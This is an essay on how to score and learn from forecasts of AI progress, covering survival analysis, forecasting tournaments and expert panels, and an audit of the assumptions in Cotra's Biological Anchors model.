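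Suppose that in 2000, 100 people each name a year for the arrival of AI. Ten name 2010, ten name 2020, and so on up to 2100. Suppose also that AI was equally likely to arrive in each of those ten years, so the group as a whole was perfectly calibrated. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the 20 predictions for 2010 and 2020 were all too early, and anyone who looked only at those would call the group far too optimistic. If AI then arrives in 2050, 40 predictions will have been too early, ten right and 50 too late.

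A much worse group, in which everyone named 2010 or 2020, would also have a 100% failure rate among its expired predictions. But all of its predictions would have expired, compared with 20% of the calibrated group's. A compiler should therefore report failures as a share of all predictions made in a given period. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failures among their 95 predictions, or 16%, although that share is low partly because many of the predictions were recent.

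Survival analysis can test AI predictions even when some of the predicted milestones have not been reached yet, if the dataset covers many separate milestones. Medical researchers use this method when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, counting each patient for as long as that patient was observed.

Suppose forecasters expected each of ten milestones to take 10 years. Three arrived, after 4, 8 and 12 years. The other seven have not arrived yet. The forecasters made four of those seven predictions 5 years ago and three 15 years ago.

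| Years since prediction | Milestones still under observation | Arrivals | Estimated chance of no arrival yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.90 × 4/5 = 0.72 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.72 × 3/4 = 0.54 |

The four newest predictions drop out after year 5 because their later outcomes aren't known yet. The estimated chance that a milestone arrives within its 10-year window is 1 − 0.72 = 28%. Counting only the milestones that have arrived would give two out of three, or 67%. The method assumes newer predictions resemble older ones, so it would be misleading if forecasters had recently switched to easier milestones.

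Survival analysis cannot test predictions about human-level AI. All the predictions in the MIRI dataset concern one event, which has not happened, so there are no arrival times to learn from. The method can still combine statements such as "by 2040" and "not before 2080" into a single estimate of the spread of opinion, but that estimate cannot be used to determine who was right.

Forecasts that give probabilities can be partly scored before the event happens. Suppose in 1976 one forecaster gave an 80% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026 and another gave 30%. If it has not arrived by then, their Brier scores for that date are 0.64 and 0.09. A third person who said "never" scores a perfect 0, so until the event happens, this partial score always favours people who gave it a lower probability. The compiler can show this by also reporting how much of each forecast remains untested, which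 is 20% for the first, 70% for the second and 100% for the third.

Another option is to score what the forecaster expected to happen along the way. In the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, experts rated the importance of several dozen research questions. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress using historical data or near-term progress received the highest rating, 4.62 out of 5, though only eight people rated it.

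### Forecasts of other technologies

Many long-range forecasts about other technologies have reached their target dates. The success rates in four studies range from 14% to 76%, so it is unclear how often such forecasts succeed.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviews 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called "very likely" by 2000 in a 1967 book. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares forecasting methods and time horizons. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applies the approach of Fye's team to forecasts at least ten years ahead, including forecasts about population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checks 1990s forecasts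 about ground warfare in 2020.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Eight judges' average rating was "good prediction" or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 1–10 | Event came close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Same set | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Same | 35% |
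| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | Technology ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Different timing rules explain part of the difference. Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. A 1990 forecast that a system would exist in 2020 counted as correct if the system arrived between 2011 and 2029. Kott and Perconti accepted anything ready by 2020, including systems in experimental use. The forecast would pass only their test if the system arrived in 2005, and only the 30% rule if it arrived in 2025.

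The 30% rule also allows longer forecasts a wider margin of error, which may be why Mullins found almost the same success rate at every horizon: 34% at 10 years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond that.

Albright's threshold was also strict. According to Muehlhauser (2017), the judges used a five-point scale on which 2 meant a good prediction that had come true and 3 meant "not yet". A forecast needed an average of 2 or lower to pass, so it failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and one gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125.

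Partial credit mattered less. The success rate for the military forecasts is 73% if only scores above one half count as successes, and 81% if scores of exactly one half count too. The choice of forecasts probably had a larger effect. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and removed the authors' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. In Mullins's study, which used one rule throughout, the success rate was 68% for a NASA report on space and 16% for a 1964 report from RAND. Kahn and Wiener's book had 12 successes out of 32, or 38%, fairly close to Albright's result.

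These rates don't measure the forecasters' skill. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains that long-range forecasts rarely come with probabilities or a baseline, and many are too vague to judge. The RAND report, for instance, predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could describe a chess program or something close to human-level AI. Kahn and Wiener came closer to giving probabilities, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident.

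Forecasts about computing were more accurate than most. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the computer and communication forecasts as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's assessment, 38 forecasts about information technologies scored 0.87 on average, while 43 about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because steady gains in capability and falling costs were already visible in 1967.

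That advantage does not necessarily extend to human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from sustained effort, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. In many of the predictions they collected, AI arrives once computers match the brain's processing power. Such a prediction is sound only if no new ideas are needed, and the people who made these predictions often did not argue for that.

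The technology studies don't settle whether forecasters lean towards optimism either. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. But Mullins measured timing errors from the date an event happened, so the comparison excluded forecasts whose predicted date had passed without the event happening, which were certainly too early.

### "Experts do no better than anyone else"

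Armstrong and Sotala based this claim on the similar spread of dates in their two mislabelled groups. AI Impacts found that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and another 30 were doubtful for other reasons. A follow-up paper that MIRI announced repeated the conclusion that expert judgement about AI timelines is poor, but it appeared before the correction.

The original comparison would have been informative with the right labels. Everyone is predicting the same event, so two groups whose predictions have the same spread of dates must end up equally accurate. Groups that predict different dates may differ in accuracy, and the edited data contain large differences. For statements made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 among 13 AGI researchers and 2051 among 16 other AI researchers. It was 2030 among six futurists and 2101 among six others.

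The AGI researchers' median prediction will prove more accurate than the other AI researchers' if AI arrives before 2042, and less accurate if it arrives later. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier, which could explain some of the gap between the medians.

Experts' disagreement and lack of feedback are better reasons to doubt their dates. In Armstrong's recount, 27% of the AI researchers' predictions were 10–25 years ahead and 23% were at least 75 years ahead. If two researchers, one from each group, made their predictions in the same year, their dates are at least 50 years apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala also cite research showing that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and someone predicting human-level AI gets almost none.

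Evidence from other technologies suggests that experts are weakest at predicting when something will happen. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting its timing. In Mullins's study, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time (38 of 80) and expert forecasts 16% (10 of 61). Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, so their low success rate may reflect that report's weaknesses more than those of experts in general.

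## Comparing short-range forecasts with outcomes

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, but the dates have passed for many shorter-range forecasts of test scores, company revenue and mathematical results. Participants in a 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI progress. A more enthusiastic group, forecasting 2025, came close on most test scores but expected AI companies to earn about half of their actual revenue. AI has already reached two test scores that the median member of a newer expert panel did not expect until 2030.

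### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT was released. Its 169 participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The table gives the probabilities that the two main groups assigned to four AI results.

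| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a test score, the probability of the outcome presumably means the chance of a score at least that high. A calibrated forecaster's percentages should average about 50% over many tests, because results would land in the upper half of the expected range as often as in the lower half. On the three tests in the table, superforecasters averaged 12% and experts 30%. Both groups' forecasts were too low, but the experts' figures are not extraordinary. If the tests were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get three figures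 as low as the experts' (43.5% or less) about 8% of the time, and three as low as the superforecasters' (20.1% or less) under 1% of the time. The tests weren't independent, because better language models raised all three scores together, so the result is closer to one large surprise than to three.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the Forecasting Research Institute found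 almost identical accuracy in the two groups overall. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Over all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat "no change" or the trend. That is little evidence of how well they forecast AI, because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. On the four results in the table, "no change" would have been the worst possible forecast. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend.

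The next large set of questions comes due in 2030. In one, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming one person as the judge makes the question easy to resolve, but the forecast then depends on Bostrom's opinions as well as on AI.

### AI Digest's survey about 2025

AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, recruited most of its 421 forecasters through its newsletter and its posts on X. Almost three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the survey's definition of HLMI seems to include physical work, unlike the definition the AI Futures Project later gave for the same forecast. Anyone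 compiling the dataset should therefore take the definition from the original survey form.

About half the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research and development.

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |
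| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

In the last column, 1 means the median forecaster expected exactly the rise that happened, and a lower number means the forecaster expected too little progress. The starting scores date from after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. People who answered earlier saw lower starting scores for three of the tests, including 2% for FrontierMath.

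That change explains why the FrontierMath forecast looks so accurate. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so combining the two groups cancelled most of the error. The starting score and the outcome also came from different testers. OpenAI measured the starting 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%.

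The RE-Bench forecast may have been less accurate than it looks. The outcome of 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if somebody had tested them. Some forecasters also predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest the problems allow, probably because they hadn't checked the limit.

Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suggests that forecasters judged the tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which could draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. But Anthropic published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that the company had set up from the full test of 40.

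Forecasters overestimated the best score on SWE-Bench Verified. They reasoned that companies were working hard on this test and that scores tend to rise quickly until they approach the maximum. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and cannot fully explain why the best score stopped near 81%. Between them, the models it tested had solved 87% of the problems, more than any single model had.

Participants could also give an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

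| Question | Intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Across all seven questions, about 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the outcome. That is close to 80%, but it comes from only seven outcomes, and the people who chose to give intervals may have been more careful than the rest.

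People who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast scores on the five benchmarks slightly more accurately than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The two groups did disagree about the benchmarks. Those who expected HLMI later predicted lower scores on FrontierMath, for example. But some people expect HLMI late because they doubt that benchmark scores measure progress towards it, and a year of benchmark results can't test that belief.

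### Three risk ratings

Four questions concerned OpenAI's ratings of the dangers its models could pose. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, which left three questions, and all three ratings rose. The median forecaster had given a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do so, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high.

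Brier score = (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

These forecasts did no better than answering 50% to each question, which would have scored 0.25. But three questions about one company's decisions can't show much about forecasting skill. If OpenAI had left the third rating unchanged, the same forecasts would have scored 0.12.

The reasons forecasters gave for the 30% are more informative. Under OpenAI's framework, a model would get a high rating if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many forecasters argued that the first condition was too hard for the models of 2025, and Epoch AI agrees that no model had met it. These forecasters did not expect models to meet the second condition either, but GPT-5.2 seems to have met it.

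### Revenue and public concern

The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at $30.4 billion, was 1.9 times the median forecast of $16 billion. Part of the error came from the out-of-date starting figure ($4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion), and the rest from expecting too little growth. The two can be separated if forecasters chose a growth rate and multiplied the starting figure by it:

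Starting figure: 6.4 / 4.7 = 1.36

Growth: (30.4 / 6.4) / (16 / 4.7) = 4.75 / 3.40 = 1.40

Total: 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.9

The two errors were therefore almost equally large. The organisers were responsible for the first, and only the second counts against the forecasters.

At least one forecaster reasoned this way. In a Planned Obsolescence review of her forecasts, Ajeya Cotra recalls predicting about $17 billion by multiplying the starting figure. She had also misread the question as asking for the full year's revenue, but this didn't affect her forecast because the figure she multiplied was already annualised. Others may also have misread the question. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to the full year's revenue, and 22 were too vague to tell.

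Cotra came third in the survey although she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. The usual advice is that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use, and she points out that her errors were the opposite.

The median forecaster also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The outcome was 0.625%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. The median forecast was therefore about three times the outcome, though only twice the 1% that Cotra gives for December 2025 alone. Some people who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and safety fears to attract much more attention.

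### Milestones in surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences reach many more researchers than tournaments do. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Someone compiling the dataset can therefore compare forecasts of the same milestone across surveys and, once it is reached, see which year's researchers came closest.

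Respondents in 2023 gave at least a 50% chance that several milestones would be feasible by 2028. Grace and colleagues mention two of them: building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a large language model (training it further for a particular purpose). Both now look feasible. RE-Bench includes a problem about fine-tuning the older model GPT-2. At the end of 2025, the best AI result on RE-Bench averaged 1.13 across the five problems tested, where 1 matches a strong solution by human experts. By November 2026, the strongest models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, which should be enough to build a payment site.

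Neither result shows that the researchers were too pessimistic. When forecasters give milestones a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, many should arrive before then. Testing these forecasts properly requires the full list of milestones, including those AI has not reached, and the probabilities that researchers gave for earlier dates.

Mathematics is a much clearer case. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a question about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. The median answer was about 2054, about 30 years away (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026 and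 proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, both less than two years after the researchers answered.

If the median researcher thought the chance was the same each year, a median of 30 years implies about a 4% chance within the first 23 months. AI solved two Millennium problems in that time, and Todd notes that by October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Bad luck for the forecasters is therefore a less likely explanation than it would be if AI had solved only one problem.

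### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run an expert panel called LEAP since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of the forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

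| Question | Median or typical forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Time horizon at 80% success by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Work done with help from AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists 4% | 5.7% |
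| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helps to, by 2040 | Experts 60% | Solved in September 2026 |

AI passed the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 about four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Months before Todd made his forecast, AI Digest's participants had forecast a higher score for the end of 2025.

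The experts forecast the programming score between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, the level that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers and the forecast of 14% is about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 did beat the forecast, but by only about three problems, which is a smaller lead than the percentages suggest. Todd gives a later figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

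The panel answered the time horizon question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest horizon at the start was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours 6 minutes. This passed the public's median forecast but was still slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. The horizon would have to grow by only 10% in the rest of the year to match the experts' 3.4 hours. If it doubled every seven months, as in METR's first chart, it would reach about 6.7 hours by 31 December. Todd's forecast of 6 hours is therefore more likely to be close than the experts' median, and would even be too low if progress kept its more recent pace.

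The panel's forecast of AI use at work had the same problem as the 2025 revenue forecast. Panellists were shown a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of a working paper. A revised version gave a range of 1.6–6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. A typical forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 therefore meant that panellists expected use to double. If the outcome of 5.7% uses the revised method, use grew only 1.4-fold, so panellists overestimated growth and their forecast was too low only because the starting figure was too low.

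On the Millennium problems, the experts' 60% was a reasonable forecast of whether AI would succeed by 2040, and its Brier score would be 0.16. They disagreed widely, with a quarter above 81% and a quarter below 30%. Their main mistake was about timing. According to Bazir, the panel gave only a 20% chance of success by 2030. Spreading that probability evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2030 gives only about a 5% chance by the end of November 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off". The dataset should date the outcome by the proof and record any later prize separately, since formal recognition can take years.

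How a forecasting question resolves can depend on a detail of its wording. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The question would have resolved within days if it had asked about restricting access rather than release.

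### Forecasts for the end of 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey about 2026, with questions on test scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. It closed on 25 January, and its questions resolve at the end of December, so nobody can score it yet. But several forecasts that Cotra published for the same date can already be judged, or nearly can.

| Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 | Position by early December |
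|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 50% success: 24 hours | Probably passed, with tasks of about a working week |
| FrontierMath: about 80% | Passed, with 94% by September |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's annualised revenue: $110 billion | Probably passed |
| AI solves the hardest problem of the 2026 mathematics olympiad: about 80% likely | Happened in July |
| AI writes a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue from scratch: about 20% likely | Very probably happened |
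| Share of Americans naming technology as the top problem: 2% | Open |

The revenue entry adds about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November to about $65 billion for Anthropic in September, for a total of about $115 billion before including xAI. This total could be somewhat too high because the two companies count sales through partners differently. Cotra had given a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

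AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on the olympiad. In 2025 the AI systems that reached gold had all failed the sixth and hardest problem. Cotra's estimate for research papers was much less accurate. Proofs of famous open problems are well above the standard of a publishable paper, although a strict grader could ask how much people had helped by choosing the problem or guiding the work.

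Cotra's 2025 forecasts were too optimistic about most benchmarks. Her 2026 forecasts were too pessimistic about FrontierMath and probably about the time horizon. A compiler who had lowered her 2026 forecasts to correct for her 2025 errors would have made the forecasts less accurate.

### Who underestimated what

Some of the panel's results are misleading about the direction of errors, because a forecast for 2030 can already prove too low in 2026 but usually can't yet prove too high. A fair count uses questions that resolve on a fixed date regardless of the outcome.

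AI Digest's questions about 2025 meet that condition. Seven of them had numerical answers, and the median forecast was too low on five of those. It was clearly too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but only slightly too low for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was too high for SWE-Bench Verified and public concern. Forecasters who expected unusually fast progress could still underestimate revenue.

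Revenue has also grown faster than both cautious and radical forecasters expected. It passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026 within the first seven months of the year. *AI 2027*, the scenario of very fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may prove an exception, since he forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026. Effects on the wider economy have been less surprising. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one.

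Members of the public expected the slowest progress on most of the panel's questions, and superforecasters expected slightly slower progress than experts. In 2022, superforecasters gave the four AI results less than half the probability that experts gave them. By spring 2026 that gap had closed or even reversed. The median superforecaster expected a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of how important AI would be to society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

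Prominent people in the industry made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by September. The prediction of an olympiad gold came true. Predictions by Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman did not, including that AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site collects what it calls the loudest predictions, and a prediction that something will happen by a certain date can be wrong only by being too early. Todd also concludes that company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

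The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was much closer to the outcomes than the tournament's forecasts were, but the two exercises differ too much to show that forecasters improved after 2022. AI Digest's participants looked one year ahead instead of up to three. They had seen ChatGPT and its successors, and most of them followed AI closely enough to read a newsletter about it.

The expert panel is a better comparison because, like the tournament, it includes superforecasters and subject experts. Its programming forecast was too low almost as soon as it closed, and its estimate for a Millennium problem was much too late. Although these are not fixed-date results, they don't suggest that the typical expert had stopped underestimating AI by 2025. The State of AI Report's one-year forecasts didn't improve either. With half credit for partly correct forecasts, their success rate was 61% for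 2022, 60% for both 2023 and 2024, and 45% for 2025, though some of the misses were overestimates.

Todd says the error lasted because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster rate. He thinks his forecasts improved after he corrected this at the end of 2025. The panel's questions for the end of 2026 will be a fairer test of whether others did the same, because they resolve on 31 December whether progress is slow or fast.

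## Finding which assumption in a forecasting model failed

A score measures how far a forecast missed but doesn't explain why. If the forecast came from a published model, researchers can look for the cause by comparing each of the model's assumptions with the data on research inputs or AI progress for the same years. They can then rerun the model, replacing one assumption at a time with the measured value, to see how much each error mattered. Some large errors hardly affect the forecast, while a modest error in a yearly growth rate can move the predicted date by decades.

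This check can start long before the predicted event, because assumptions about spending or chip prices can be compared with actual figures every year. Few other methods can test a long-range forecast of advanced AI that early.

### What Biological Anchors calculated

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report usually called Biological Anchors. It estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI explains that the report's forecasting model has two parts: the compute that training would take with 2020 methods, and the compute a developer could afford in each later year.

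Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra made six guesses based on the human brain and its evolution. Three assume a neural network with about the brain's processing power and differ in how long the network must act before it is clear whether a change to it helped.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's processing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
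| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All processing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six guesses were far too low.

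For the other half, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years. These assumptions gave an 8% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

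### Comparing the growth rates

Doubling and halving times are easier to compare when converted to yearly growth. For example, spending that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.4 a year. Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's rates with measurements from Epoch AI.

| | Cotra's yearly growth | Measured yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
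| Compute for the largest training runs | 1.4 (spending) × 1.3 (price) = 1.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together, or "effective compute" | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander considers Cotra's figures for spending and price close, and blames algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. The gap compounds quickly:

Assumed gain over five years: 1.3⁵ = 3.7-fold

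Measured gain over five years: 3.0⁵ = 243-fold

Ratio: 243 / 3.7 = 65

(Alexander also writes that Cotra expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year. That is the measured growth in compute alone, and her own rates multiply to 2.4.)

The measured rate is uncertain, so the size of Cotra's error depends on which estimate the compiler uses. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, which fit a figure of about 3-fold a year. Other estimates range from under 2-fold a year to MIRI's 60-fold. If the true rate was only 2-fold, Cotra's assumption is still too low, but the gap over five years is 9-fold instead of 65-fold.

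Compute growth looks like a second large error, since 3.6-fold a year is twice Cotra's rate. Longer training runs, which she left out, explain part of the difference. But her rates describe the years after 2025, because she expected a rapid build-up before then and a slower pace afterwards. The fair test for 2020–2025 is whether she got the size of the largest run in 2025 right. Her spreadsheet had a dollar buying 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that year:

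$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took over 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so Cotra's forecast of training run size was roughly right.

Cotra was partly lucky. In 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives three reasons: newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Together these corrections multiply the figure by 6 to 13.5. At the revised price, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $105 million instead of $1 billion. Her 2020 figures had therefore overestimated both the price of computing and the amount anyone would spend on one run. The two errors largely cancelled, so someone who compared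 only the final compute figure would have missed both.

### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which measured progress of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but cannot yet measure progress on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

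A compiler can use this history to split the 65-fold error into two factors. Cotra's lowering of the rate from 1.68-fold to 1.3-fold a year accounts for a factor of (1.68/1.3)⁵ = 3.6. The difference between the image-recognition rate and the measured rate for language models accounts for a factor of (3.0/1.68)⁵ = 18. Most of the error therefore came from the image-recognition evidence rather than Cotra's adjustment. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while progress at the frontier of AI was faster.

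### Replacing one assumption at a time

A large error in an input does not always have a large effect on the forecast. To test the effect, consider the medium-horizon anchor, which had the most weight. Training becomes affordable when

4 × 10²⁶ × gᵗ × A = 3 × 10³⁴

where t is the number of years after the start of 2025, g is the yearly growth in compute and A is the total gain from better algorithms since 2020. For this anchor, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two years, up to a limit of 1,000-fold. The calculation below leaves out the other anchors and the limit on spending, so it gives an earlier date than the full model.

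| Change to Cotra's assumptions | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
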